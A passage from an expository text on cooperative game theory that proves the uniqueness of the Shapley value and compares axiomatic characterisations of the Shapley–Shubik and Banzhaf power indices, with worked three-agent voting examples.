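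$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} c_R.$$

Each step has exactly one solution, so every TU game has exactly one such list of coefficients. In other words, the $2^n - 1$ unanimity games form a basis of the space of TU games. *Symmetries of Quasi-Values* (2012) credits this basis to Shapley's original paper.

Additivity now lets us evaluate the terms one by one and add up the results:

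$$p_i(v) = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} p_i(c_T\, u_T) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on $v$, so any two indices that satisfy the four axioms agree on every TU game.

Suppose two firms can earn 10 and 20 alone, and 50 together. The coefficients are 10 for the first firm, 20 for the second and $50 - 10 - 20 = 20$ for the pair. Each firm gets its own coefficient and half of the pair's, so the values are 20 and 30.

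We still have to check that the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, since otherwise there might be no such index. Symmetry, the null property and additivity follow from its formula, as they did for simple games. To prove efficiency, we fix any order of the agents and add up what each contributes on arrival. The intermediate worths cancel, leaving $v(N) - v(\emptyset) = v(N)$. The total is the same in every order, so the average contributions also sum to $v(N)$.

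*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) assumes linearity in its statement of the theorem, which also requires that multiplying a game by a number multiplies its values by that number. This proof needs only additivity because the other three axioms already determine the value of $c\,u_T$ for every $c$.

The original theorem also covered fewer games. According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no common member never lose by merging, and Dubey's paper gave a simpler proof for all TU games. If $T$ has at least two members and $c$ is negative, $c\,u_T$ is not superadditive, so the sum above can contain games outside Shapley's class. The remedy is to move the negative terms to the other side:

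$$v + \sum_{c_T < 0} (-c_T)\, u_T = \sum_{c_T > 0} c_T\, u_T.$$

If $v$ is superadditive, so is every game in this equation. Additivity then applies to both sides, and $p_i(v)$ is the only unknown.

### Why this proof does not cover voting rules

Shapley's theorem is about indices defined on all TU games, but an index of voting power only has to assign values to simple games.

Take simple majority among three agents. Single agents have coefficient 0, pairs have coefficient 1, and the full coalition has $1 - 3 = -2$, so

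$$v = u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} + u_{\{2,3\}} - 2u_{\{1,2,3\}}.$$

Each agent belongs to two of the pairs, so Shapley's proof gives it $1/2 + 1/2 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The answer is right, but the calculation needs a value for $-2u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, which isn't a voting rule.

An axiom imposes one constraint for each game, or pair of games, to which it applies. If we shrink the class of games, some constraints disappear. An index that satisfied all the constraints still satisfies those that remain, but other indices may now satisfy them too.

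With three agents, efficiency, symmetry and the null property determine every value in 12 of the 18 simple games. The other six are [3; 2, 1, 1], the game [2; 2, 1, 1], in which agent 1 wins alone and the other two win together, and the versions of these two games in which agent 2 or agent 3 has the large weight. In each of the six, two agents are interchangeable and no agent is null. In [3; 2, 1, 1], for example, the three axioms only require the values to have the form $(1-2x, x, x)$. Here $x$ can be any number, and it can differ across the six games. The Shapley–Shubik index has $x = 1/6$ in all six, and the normalised Banzhaf index has $x = 1/5$.

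On TU games, additivity would remove this freedom. Since [3; 2, 1, 1] equals $u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} - u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, an additive index with the usual values on unanimity games must give agent 1 a value of $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$. The normalised Banzhaf index gives 3/5, so it has no additive extension to TU games. Shapley's axioms do not require such an extension when they are applied only to simple games.

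But the TU proof doesn't need all TU games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a game $v$ even if we apply them only to $v$, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. A subgame keeps the members of one coalition and makes everyone else null. For three-agent majority, the subgames on the pairs are $u_{\{1,2\}}$, $u_{\{1,3\}}$ and $u_{\{2,3\}}$. Their sum minus $v$ is $2u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, which is all that the calculation above required. But this collection still contains games that are not simple, so the result doesn't help with voting rules.

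Shapley's axioms are sufficient if we enlarge the class slightly, as in Dubey's result for yes–no rules where extra supporters may turn a win into a loss. To see why, let $e_S$ be the game in which $S$ is the only winning coalition. Any game in this larger class is the sum of the games $e_S$ for its winning coalitions, and additivity applies because no two of the games $e_S$ share a winning coalition.

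We can find the values of these games by working down from the full coalition. With three agents, $e_{\{1,2,3\}}$ is the unanimity game on everyone, with values (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Since $u_{\{1,2\}} = e_{\{1,2\}} + e_{\{1,2,3\}}$, the values for $e_{\{1,2\}}$ are

$$(1/2, 1/2, 0) - (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (1/6, 1/6, -1/3).$$

Agent 3 has a negative value because its arrival turns a win into a loss. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] is $e_{\{1,2\}} + e_{\{1,3\}} + e_{\{1,2,3\}}$, so its values are

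$$(1/6, 1/6, -1/3) + (1/6, -1/3, 1/6) + (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).$$

The free number $x$ no longer appears. But few people would want a power index to depend on rules under which adding a supporter can defeat a proposal, and Dubey's other theorem avoids such rules.

### Dubey's proof for simple games

Let $p$ be any index on simple games that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null property and transfer. Dubey proves that $p$ must be the Shapley–Shubik index by induction on $m$, the number of minimal winning coalitions of a game.

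If the game has only one minimal winning coalition $T$ ($m = 1$), it is the unanimity game on $T$. As shown above, efficiency, symmetry and the null property give each member of $T$ a value of $1/|T|$ and everyone else 0.

**More than one.** Now let $m$ be at least 2, and suppose that the axioms determine $p$ in every game with fewer than $m$ minimal winning coalitions. Let $T_1, \dots, T_m$ be those of $v$, and split off the last one:

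$$x = u_{T_1} \vee \dots \vee u_{T_{m-1}}, \qquad y = u_{T_m}.$$

A coalition wins in $v$ exactly when it contains one of $T_1, \dots, T_m$, so $v = x \vee y$. The transfer axiom gives

$$p_i(v) = p_i(x) + p_i(y) - p_i(x \wedge y).$$

The game $x$ has $m-1$ minimal winning coalitions and $y$ has one, so by assumption we know the values of both. That leaves $x \wedge y$. To win in it, a coalition must contain $T_m$ and also at least one of $T_1, \dots, T_{m-1}$. In other words, it must contain one of the $m-1$ unions

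$$T_1 \cup T_m, \; \dots, \; T_{m-1} \cup T_m.$$

Every minimal winning coalition of $x \wedge y$ is therefore one of these unions, so $x \wedge y$ has at most $m-1$ minimal winning coalitions (fewer if two unions coincide or one contains another). This means we know the values of $x \wedge y$ as well, and the equation determines $p_i(v)$. By induction, the axioms determine $p$ in every simple game. Since the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the axioms, $p$ must be the Shapley–Shubik index.

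Kurz (2016), in *Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index*, states the induction step as a separate lemma that relies on the transfer axiom alone. The proof uses efficiency, symmetry and the null property only for unanimity games.

### The induction on three-agent majority

Three-agent majority has the minimal winning coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Splitting off {2, 3} leaves $x = u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3\}}$, which is [3; 2, 1, 1]. This game has two minimal winning coalitions, so we have to split it first.

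| Game | Values | Axioms used |
|---|---|---|
| $u_{\{1,2\}}$ | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | efficiency, symmetry, null property |
| $u_{\{1,3\}}$ | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | efficiency, symmetry, null property |
| $u_{\{2,3\}}$ | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | efficiency, symmetry, null property |
| $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | efficiency, symmetry |
| [3; 2, 1, 1] $= u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3\}}$ | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | transfer |
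| majority = [3; 2, 1, 1] $\vee\; u_{\{2,3\}}$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | transfer |

In the last step, the unions of {2, 3} with {1, 2} and with {1, 3} are both {1, 2, 3}. The minimum is therefore unanimity among all three agents, with one minimal winning coalition where the proof allows two. Transfer gives

$$(2/3, 1/6, 1/6) + (0, 1/2, 1/2) - (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).$$

We could have had this answer at once from efficiency and symmetry, since all three agents are interchangeable, so the last line is only a check. Transfer does its real work in the line above, where it sets the free number $x$ to 1/6. It does the same for [2; 2, 1, 1], the maximum of $u_{\{1\}}$ and $u_{\{2,3\}}$:

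$$(1, 0, 0) + (0, 1/2, 1/2) - (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).$$

The other four undetermined games are relabelled versions of these two, so transfer settles all six.

The rule for three couples, in which a coalition needs all of AB, all of CD or all of EF, is a less obvious case. All six agents plainly have the same role, but the symmetry axiom doesn't require them to have equal values. A and C are not interchangeable, because a coalition consisting of B alone wins if A joins and loses if C joins. Symmetry only makes the two members of each couple equal. Splitting off EF gives the following values for each agent:

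| Game | A and B | C and D | E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$: all of AB or all of CD | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $y$: all of EF | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x \wedge y$: all of ABEF or all of CDEF | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| $x \vee y$: the whole rule | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Here the minimum has two minimal winning coalitions, the most that can occur in the proof when $m = 3$. Every agent gets 1/6, even though no axiom compares A with C directly. More generally, the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies all four axioms, and it is anonymous. The four axioms therefore imply anonymity, although the list contains only the weaker symmetry axiom.

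### How the two proofs compare

If we keep applying transfer until only unanimity games are left, we get a single formula:

$$p_i(v) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\}} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, p_i(u_{T_I}), \qquad T_I = \bigcup_{l \in I} T_l.$$

The formula adds the values for the single coalitions $T_l$, subtracts those for the unions of two, adds those for the unions of three, and so on. Einy and Haimanko use it to show that the values on unanimity games determine any index that satisfies transfer. They take it from a 1987 paper by Einy that omitted the proof, which Abe has since written out.

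For three-agent majority, the formula has three terms for the pairs. Each of the three unions of two pairs is {1, 2, 3}, and so is the union of all three pairs, so the unanimity game on everyone appears three times with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The net coefficients are 1, 1, 1 and −2, the same as in Shapley's decomposition. They must match because the same alternating sum holds for the games themselves, and each game has only one list of coefficients.

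The two proofs therefore arrive at the same sum, but they use different games. Shapley's proof evaluates the game $-2u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, while Dubey's evaluates $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$, which is a voting rule, and multiplies the resulting value by −2. Dubey's proof applies the axioms only to simple games, so it works for an index defined only on those games.

The formula is useful for proofs but impractical for computation. In the UN Security Council, a minimal winning coalition consists of the five permanent members and four of the other ten, so there are 210 such coalitions, and the alternating sum has $2^{210} - 1$ terms, about $1.6 \times 10^{63}$. Shapley's decomposition merges the terms with the same union, which leaves at most $2^{15} - 1 = 32{,}767$ terms.

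By itself, Dubey's induction shows only that at most one index can satisfy the axioms, because it applies efficiency, symmetry and the null property only to unanimity games, while the axioms impose them on every simple game. The proof therefore also needs a separate check that the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the axioms. The induction step does not depend on the value $1/|T|$. With $1/2^{|T|-1}$ instead, the same steps lead to the absolute Banzhaf index.

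### Transfer instead of additivity on TU games

The transfer axiom also applies to TU games if we take the maximum and minimum of the two games' worths for each coalition. *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values* (Feltkamp, 1995) extends Dubey's characterisation, and the similar one for the Banzhaf index, to other classes of games, including the class of all TU games. Shapley's theorem therefore remains true when the weaker transfer axiom replaces additivity. This matters to anyone who doubts additivity, which *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes as a desirable technical property with arguably less normative appeal than the other axioms.

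Transfer is strictly weaker than additivity on TU games. Additivity implies transfer, as we saw earlier, but the index $p_i(v) = v(\{i\})^2$ satisfies transfer without being additive. Taking the maximum and minimum of two numbers only reorders them, so the sum of their squares stays the same and transfer holds. The index isn't additive because doubling a game quadruples the index, while additivity would require it to double.

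Together with the other three axioms, though, transfer determines every value, which we can show using games with only one coalition of nonzero worth. In the game where every coalition has worth 0, every agent is null and gets 0. If two games have no negative worths and no coalition has positive worth in both, their minimum is the zero game and their maximum is their sum, so transfer implies that their values add up, as they would under additivity. The same is true of two games with no positive worths if no coalition has negative worth in both, with maximum and minimum exchanged.

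Let $c\,e_S$ be the game in which $S$ has worth $c$ and every other coalition has worth 0. The scaled unanimity game $c\,u_T$ is the sum of the games $c\,e_S$ over all $S$ that contain $T$. We already know the values of $c\,u_T$, so we can find those of every $c\,e_S$ by working down from the full coalition, as we did for voting rules in which a supporter can cause a defeat. These values determine $p$ in every game whose worths are all nonnegative or all nonpositive. For any other game $v$, we apply transfer to $v$ and the zero game:

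$$p_i(v) = p_i(v \vee 0) + p_i(v \wedge 0).$$

The game $v \vee 0$ keeps the positive worths of $v$ and replaces the negative ones with 0, and $v \wedge 0$ does the reverse, so we know both terms on the right. This leaves only the Shapley value, which is additive. For TU games, transfer therefore implies additivity when combined with efficiency, symmetry and the null property.

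## Characterising the Banzhaf index by changing the efficiency axiom

The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies three of Dubey's four axioms (symmetry, the null property and transfer) but fails efficiency. The obvious way to characterise it is to keep those three and replace efficiency with an axiom that requires a different total. Dubey and Shapley did this in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*.

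### A total that depends on the rule

Let $s_i(v)$ be agent $i$'s number of swings in the simple game $v$. In place of efficiency, the new axiom requires

$$\sum_{i \in N} p_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{i \in N} s_i(v).$$

The total now varies from rule to rule. For example, it is 5/4 in [3; 2, 1, 1] and 3/2 in simple majority among three agents.

The uniqueness proof again starts with the unanimity game on a set $T$ of $t$ agents. A member of $T$ swings a coalition exactly when the coalition already contains the other $t-1$ members. The $n-t$ agents outside $T$ can be in the coalition or not, so each member has $2^{n-t}$ swings, and the required total is

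$$\frac{t \cdot 2^{n-t}}{2^{n-1}} = \frac{t}{2^{t-1}}.$$

By the null property and symmetry, the members of $T$ share this total equally, so each gets $1/2^{t-1}$ instead of the $1/t$ it would get under efficiency.

From here, Dubey's induction on the number of minimal winning coalitions works as before. For [3; 2, 1, 1], which is $u_{\{1,2\}} \vee u_{\{1,3\}}$, transfer gives

$$(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) - (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) = (3/4, 1/4, 1/4).$$

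The absolute Banzhaf index satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only index on simple games that does. The factor $1/2^{n-1}$ only sets the scale. If we leave it out of the axiom, the same proof gives the number of swings instead.

### Why the total looks circular

The axiom requires the total to equal the sum of the agents' absolute Banzhaf values, so it already contains the index it is supposed to justify. Someone who has not yet decided to count all swings equally has no reason to accept the axiom.

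The same trick works for any index $q$ that satisfies symmetry, the null property and transfer. If the fourth axiom requires the values to sum to $\sum_i q_i(v)$, then in the unanimity game on a coalition $T$, the members of $T$ share this total equally, as they do under $q$. Transfer extends the agreement to every simple game, so $q$ is the only index that satisfies the four axioms.

In Haimanko's example, $q_i(v) = v(\{i\})$, the total is the number of agents who can win alone. Requiring the agents' values to add up to this total characterises $q$, which assigns zero to every agent in a three-agent majority vote. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't give a reason to use the index.

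A defender of the 1979 axiom could reply that the total is meaningful, because if every agent votes by tossing a fair coin, it is the expected number of agents who could reverse the result by switching their own vote. In three-agent majority, nobody can do this after a unanimous vote, which has probability 1/4, and two agents can after a 2–1 vote, so the expected number is 3/2. Dubey and Shapley also describe several theories, in fields from sociology to electrical engineering, that are formally equivalent to Banzhaf's, so giving every swing equal weight clearly appeals to people with other purposes. But the fair-coin assumption is the one in dispute, and a different model of how agents vote would give a different expected number.

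### What happens when two agents merge

Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) does not use the total. According to a review, the paper keeps three of Dubey and Shapley's axioms and replaces the fourth with one that "has an intuitive meaning". The new axiom compares a game with the smaller game that results when two agents merge.

Suppose agent $j$ merges into agent $i$. Agent $j$ leaves the game, and from then on agent $i$ brings $j$'s support to every coalition it joins. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, pictures $j$ as sitting on $i$'s shoulders. The merged game $v_{ij}$ has the agents $N \setminus \{j\}$ and the worths

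$$v_{ij}(K) = v(K) \text{ if } i \notin K, \qquad v_{ij}(K) = v(K \cup \{j\}) \text{ if } i \in K.$$

In a weighted game, merging just adds the two weights. The axiom of *2-efficiency* requires the merged agent to get the sum of the two original values:

$$p_i(v_{ij}) = p_i(v) + p_j(v).$$

Since the two games have different numbers of agents, the axiom applies to an index defined for every $n$.

We can test it on [3; 2, 1, 1]. If agents 2 and 3 merge, the game becomes [3; 2, 2], in which both agents must say yes. If agents 1 and 2 merge, it becomes [3; 3, 1], and the merged agent is a dictator. The two classical indices and the normalised Banzhaf index give the same values in games with two agents, so the merged agent's value doesn't depend on which index we use.

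| | Merging 2 and 3 | Merging 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the merged agent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum before, absolute Banzhaf | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 |
| Sum before, Shapley–Shubik | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Sum before, normalised Banzhaf | 1/5 + 1/5 = 2/5 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |

Only the absolute Banzhaf index passes. To see that it always does, take any coalition $K$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, and write $Ki$, $Kj$ and $Kij$ for $K$ with one or both of them added. Each of the two agents can join $K$ before or after the other, which makes four contributions:

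$$[v(Ki) - v(K)] + [v(Kj) - v(K)] + [v(Kij) - v(Kj)] + [v(Kij) - v(Ki)] = 2\,[v(Kij) - v(K)].$$

The worths of $Ki$ and $Kj$ cancel, leaving twice the merged agent's contribution to $K$. The factor 2 turns $1/2^{n-1}$ into $1/2^{n-2}$, which is the constant in the Banzhaf index for a game with $n-1$ agents.

The cancellation depends on giving all four contributions the same weight. The Shapley formula generally weights the contributions to $K$ differently from the contributions to $Ki$ and $Kj$, so the worths of $Ki$ and $Kj$ do not cancel.

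This also explains why *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes the Banzhaf value as the only probabilistic value that satisfies 2-efficiency. Probabilistic values are weighted averages of an agent's contributions. If the weights depend only on coalition size, the cancellation requires neighbouring sizes to have equal weights, so all sizes must have the same weight.

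Merging two agents can change their total value if the other agents are not equally likely to say yes or no. In the *weighted Banzhaf values*, each of the other agents says yes with some fixed probability $r$. Agent 2 decides the outcome of [3; 2, 1, 1] when agent 1 says yes and agent 3 says no, which has probability $r(1-r)$. By symmetry, agent 3 has the same value, so their total is $2r(1-r)$. Once they merge, they decide whenever agent 1 says yes, which has probability $r$. For $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, the two values are equal only at $r = 1/2$.

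### Lehrer's two theorems

Lehrer's main theorems use a weaker condition than 2-efficiency, that merging never hurts:

$$p_i(v_{ij}) \ge p_i(v) + p_j(v).$$

The Shapley–Shubik index does not satisfy even this condition. Under unanimity among three agents, each agent has an index of 1/3, so two of them have 2/3 in total. If those two merge, the merged agent has only 1/2.

On simple games, Lehrer's axioms are symmetry, the dummy axiom, transfer and this inequality. On all TU games, additivity replaces transfer, and the absolute Banzhaf index becomes the *Banzhaf value*, which has the same formula. Casajus later showed that symmetry is redundant in both lists. Lehrer called the inequality "superadditivity" and also allowed a variant in which the merged agent may bring either or both of its members to a coalition, whichever gives the highest worth. The two versions are the same on simple games,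 because adding members to a coalition in a simple game never lowers its worth.

On TU games, an inequality can determine exact values because we can apply it to $-v$ as well as to $v$. By additivity, the values of $-v$ are the negatives of those of $v$, so the inequality for $-v$ is the reverse of the one for $v$. Together they give 2-efficiency.

The negative of a voting rule is not a voting rule, so on simple games the argument has to use transfer instead. With two agents, the rules "either agent suffices" and "both must agree" are the maximum and minimum of the two dictatorships. Each agent gets 1 in its own dictatorship and 0 in the other's, so by transfer the two agents' values, summed over both rules, total 2. Under either rule, merging the agents leaves a dictator with value 1, so the two agents' values under that rule sum to at most 1. Both sums must therefore be exactly 1, and by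 symmetry each agent gets 1/2 under each rule.

For example, with three agents, the maximum of the dictatorship of agent 1 and the unanimity game on {2, 3} is the weighted voting game [2; 2, 1, 1], and their minimum is the unanimity game on all three agents.

- In the two original games, agents 1 and 2 have values that total 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. By transfer, they have the same total across the maximum and the minimum.
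- Merging agents 1 and 2 makes a dictator in [2; 2, 1, 1], so they have at most 1 there.
- Merging them in three-agent unanimity leaves two-agent unanimity, so they have at most 1/2 there.

The two bounds also add up to 3/2, so both must hold with equality. Agents 1 and 2 therefore have a total value of 1/2 in three-agent unanimity, or 1/4 each. The same comparison works for larger sets, and each extra member halves each agent's value, giving $1/2^{t-1}$ for unanimity among $t$ agents. Dubey's induction then covers the remaining simple games, and no step of the argument uses the number of swings.

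### Merging and the dummy axiom are enough

If we require equality from the start, we need only one other axiom. Casajus proved, without assuming symmetry, additivity or transfer, that the Banzhaf value is the only index on all TU games that satisfies 2-efficiency and the dummy axiom.

The proof has to produce symmetry from merging. Take unanimity among three agents and call their values $a$, $b$ and $c$. If agent 3 merges into agent 1, we get unanimity between agents 1 and 2, where agent 1 has $a + c$. If agent 3 merges into agent 2 instead, we get the same two-agent game, where agent 2 has $b + c$. Merging those two agents leaves a single dictator, who gets 1 by the dummy axiom. Hence

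$$a + b + 2c = 1.$$

Repeating the argument with agents 1 and 2 in the role of agent 3 gives $2a + b + c = 1$ and $a + 2b + c = 1$. The only solution is $a = b = c = 1/4$, so each agent gets 1/2 in the two-agent unanimity game. The same steps give each agent 1/2 in the two-agent game where either agent suffices. The only other simple games with two agents are the two dictatorships, where the dummy axiom determines the values.

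In TU games, two agents can also differ in what they earn alone. The two firms from earlier, for example, earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. Casajus's method splits off the second firm's extra 10 as a separate dummy agent. In the remaining game, each firm earns 10 alone and the two earn 40 together, so by symmetry each gets 20. Merging the dummy back into the second firm raises its value to 30.

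Lehrer had already observed that the values for two agents determine all the others under 2-efficiency. With three or more agents, merging tells us what each pair has in total, and from three such totals we can recover a single value:

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_i + p_j) + (p_i + p_k) - (p_j + p_k)\big].$$

In [3; 2, 1, 1], each pair that includes agent 1 has a total of 1, and the pair of agents 2 and 3 has a total of 1/2. Agent 1 therefore gets $(1 + 1 - 1/2)/2 = 3/4$, and agents 2 and 3 get $(1 + 1/2 - 1)/2 = 1/4$ each. The values for three agents then determine those for four, and so on.

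Casajus shows that the result also holds on superadditive TU games, and on superadditive simple games, which are voting rules where two coalitions with no common member never both win. The result fails if "simple" means only that worths are 0 or 1, because an index that equals the Banzhaf value when the full coalition wins and gives everyone 0 when it loses then also satisfies both axioms. Adding the transfer axiom excludes this index. The problem doesn't arise for simple games as defined here, because the full coalition always wins and every step of the proof for voting rules stays within that class.

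### Asking less than merging does

Haimanko's *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* (2018) weakens the comparison further. The axiom in the title requires that for any two agents $i$ and $j$ in any simple game $v$, there be some agent $k$ in some simple game $w$ with

$$p_i(v) + p_j(v) = p_k(w).$$

An index that satisfies 2-efficiency also satisfies this axiom, since $w$ can be the merged game with a null agent added to restore the number of agents. The axiom requires only that a pair's power always be an amount that an individual could have. It doesn't specify $w$ or require that the two agents have formed an alliance.

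The Shapley–Shubik index fails in [3; 2, 1, 1], where agents 1 and 2 have a combined index of 5/6. No single agent can have 5/6 in a three-agent game. A dictator has 1, and any other agent has at most 2/3, because either it loses alone and is never the pivot when it arrives first, or the others can win without it and it is never the pivot when it arrives last. The comparison has to keep the number of agents fixed, because a single agent can have 5/6 in a larger game. One example is the six-agent game where a coalition wins exactly when it contains agent 1 and at least one other agent, which gives agent 1 an index of 5/6.

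Haimanko's axioms for simple games are this one, transfer, anonymity or symmetry, the dummy axiom, and a strengthened form of *positivity*. Ordinary positivity rules out negative values, and the stronger form also rules out giving every agent 0 in any game. A three-agent example shows why the stronger form is necessary. An agent gets 1/2 for swinging the empty coalition, 1/2 for swinging the coalition of both other agents, and nothing for other swings. Each agent's value and each pair's sum is then 0, 1/2 or 1. This index satisfies all the other axioms but gives everyone 0 in a majority vote.

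Dubey, Einy and Haimanko instead used two-tier voting to characterise the index in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index*. Their axioms for simple games are positivity (nobody has a negative value, and somebody has a positive one), transfer, and *composition*. The composition axiom says that a voter's overall power equals their power within their constituency multiplied by the power of the constituency's delegate.

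Suppose a committee of three decides by majority. Two members vote as they choose, and the third is a delegate who follows the majority of three constituents. A constituent decides the delegate's vote with probability 1/2, and the delegate decides the committee's with probability 1/2. The product, 1/4, equals the 4/16 found by counting swings among the five voters. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the product is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but a constituent's index in the five-voter game is 2/15.

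The product formula holds for the Banzhaf index here because, when an odd number of voters each toss a fair coin, their majority is also equally likely to go either way. In *Composition independence in compound games*, Haimanko (2019) replaces the formula with the weaker requirement that a voter's power not depend on the rules inside other constituencies, and adds further standard axioms to compensate.

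### Moving worth between coalitions

*Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance and the Banzhaf value* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014), a working paper from Besançon, characterises the Banzhaf value without using alliances or delegates. It uses the dummy axiom and *strong transfer invariance* on all TU games with a fixed set of agents. Strong transfer invariance requires agent $i$'s value to stay the same when the worth of one coalition containing $i$ falls by some amount and the worth of another coalition containing $i$ rises by the same amount. Despite its name, it is not a version of Dubey's transfer axiom.

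Their concluding remarks describe a procedure that amounts to a proof. In [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, an average of 3/4. Suppose we move 1/4 of worth to {1} from each of {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Every coalition that contains agent 1 then has worth 3/4, while the others still have 0. Agent 1 is now a dummy who always adds 3/4, so its value is 3/4 by the dummy axiom. None of the three moves could change its value, so it was also 3/4 in the original game. In any TU game, similar moves can make each of an agent's contributions equal to their average, which is the Banzhaf value.

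The null property could not replace the dummy axiom here. For example, half the Banzhaf value also satisfies strong transfer invariance and gives null agents 0.

This proof uses games with a worth of 3/4, and the theorem is false if we allow only voting rules. The square of the absolute Banzhaf index is a counterexample. It gives null agents 0 and dictators 1, as the dummy axiom requires of simple games. It also depends only on an agent's number of swings, which stays the same when a win moves from one of the agent's coalitions to another. Yet it gives agent 1 a value of 9/16 instead of 3/4.

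Béal and colleagues interpret the axiom by supposing that a coalition's size plays no part in how coalitions form. This assumption is intelligible and easier to debate than an axiom that sets the total to the sum of the Banzhaf values. Still, the axiom is very close to the formula. Moving worth from one of an agent's coalitions to another leaves the agent's value unchanged only if all its coalitions have equal weight, which is true of the Banzhaf value but not the Shapley value. With three agents, for example, moving an amount $x$ from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2} lowers agent 1's Shapley value by $x/3 - x/6 = x/6$.

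| Source | Axioms | Class of games |
|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* | Symmetry, null property, transfer, total equal to the number of swings over $2^{n-1}$ | Simple games |
| Lehrer | Symmetry, dummy, transfer, merging never hurts | Simple games |
| Lehrer | Symmetry, dummy, additivity, merging never hurts | All TU games |
| Casajus | Dummy, 2-efficiency | All TU games; superadditive TU games; superadditive simple games |
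| *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* | Anonymity or symmetry, dummy, transfer, strengthened positivity, equivalence to individual power | Simple games |
| *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* | Positivity, transfer, composition | Simple games |
| Béal and colleagues | Dummy, strong transfer invariance | All TU games, fixed set of agents |

### What merging assumes about alliances

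The 2-efficiency axiom is the easiest of these replacements for the total to explain to someone choosing an index, but it makes strong assumptions about what an alliance is.

The merged agent always votes as a block, so 2-efficiency makes the two allies' combined importance independent of what the original rule did when they disagreed. In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], for example, agent 1 needs only one of the other two and can play them off against each other. Under three-agent unanimity, it needs both, so each of them has a veto. If agents 2 and 3 merge, both games become two-agent unanimity. The axiom therefore requires the pair to be equally important in both games, and the absolute Banzhaf index gives it 1/2 in each. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the pair 1/3 in the first game and 2/3 in the second. Anyone who thinks two agents are stronger together when each has a veto must reject 2-efficiency.

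The axiom also places no condition on agents outside the alliance. When agents 2 and 3 merge in [3; 2, 1, 1], agent 1's value falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although the pair gains nothing. This makes sense if the values are chances of deciding a vote, because agent 1 used to need a yes from either of two independent voters and now needs one from a single block. If the values are shares of a prize, it is hard to see who receives the quarter that agent 1 loses.

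2-efficiency also means that an agent cannot change its total importance by splitting in two. This is attractive for shareholdings, since nobody should gain control of a company by registering a stake under two names. But the game with two names treats them as separate voters who may disagree. If one owner directs both, the merged game is the right description, and no axiom is needed to relate the two games.

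The neutrality does not extend to larger alliances either. If all three agents merge, the result is a dictator with value 1. Before the merger, their absolute Banzhaf values sum to 3/2 under majority rule and to 3/4 under unanimity, so the merger looks like a loss in the first case and a gain in the second. An argument for 2-efficiency therefore has to explain why pairs are special, because a general principle that alliances should make no difference would also apply to larger alliances, where the index violates it.

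Casajus points out that efficiency is also a merging condition. The Shapley value satisfies "N-efficiency", meaning that the sum of the values does not change when all the agents merge into one. The Banzhaf value is instead neutral to mergers of two agents. When there are only two agents, these mergers are the same and the indices coincide. With three or more, no index that satisfies the dummy axiom can be neutral to both kinds of merger, because only the Banzhaf value is neutral to mergers of pairs.

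## Deciding whether importance should add up to a fixed total

Efficiency sets the agents' total importance at 1 in every voting rule. Suppose a committee of three switches from unanimity to simple majority. An efficient and symmetric index gives each member 1/3 before and after the change, while the absolute Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 1/2 for all three. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use this example to separate two notions of voting power, which they and William Zwicker had named in 1998:

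- *P-power* is an agent's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides among its members.
- *I-power* is an agent's potential influence over whether proposals pass.

Efficiency is hard to dispute for shares. The prize is the same size under both rules and is fully distributed, so the three members can't all gain from the switch. For influence, the agents' chances of being decisive need not sum to 1, because two agents can be decisive in the same vote, as both winners are in a 2–1 majority vote.

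### Shares of a prize and influence over the outcome

The two notions of power involve different motives. If power is a share, agents want office or spoils, and they bargain before the vote over who will join the winning coalition and what each member will get. If power is influence, agents vote for the proposals they like, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover point out that shares make little sense under a secret ballot, because nobody can check whether the parties to a bargain voted as they promised. This problem doesn't arise for influence, which doesn't depend on a bargain.

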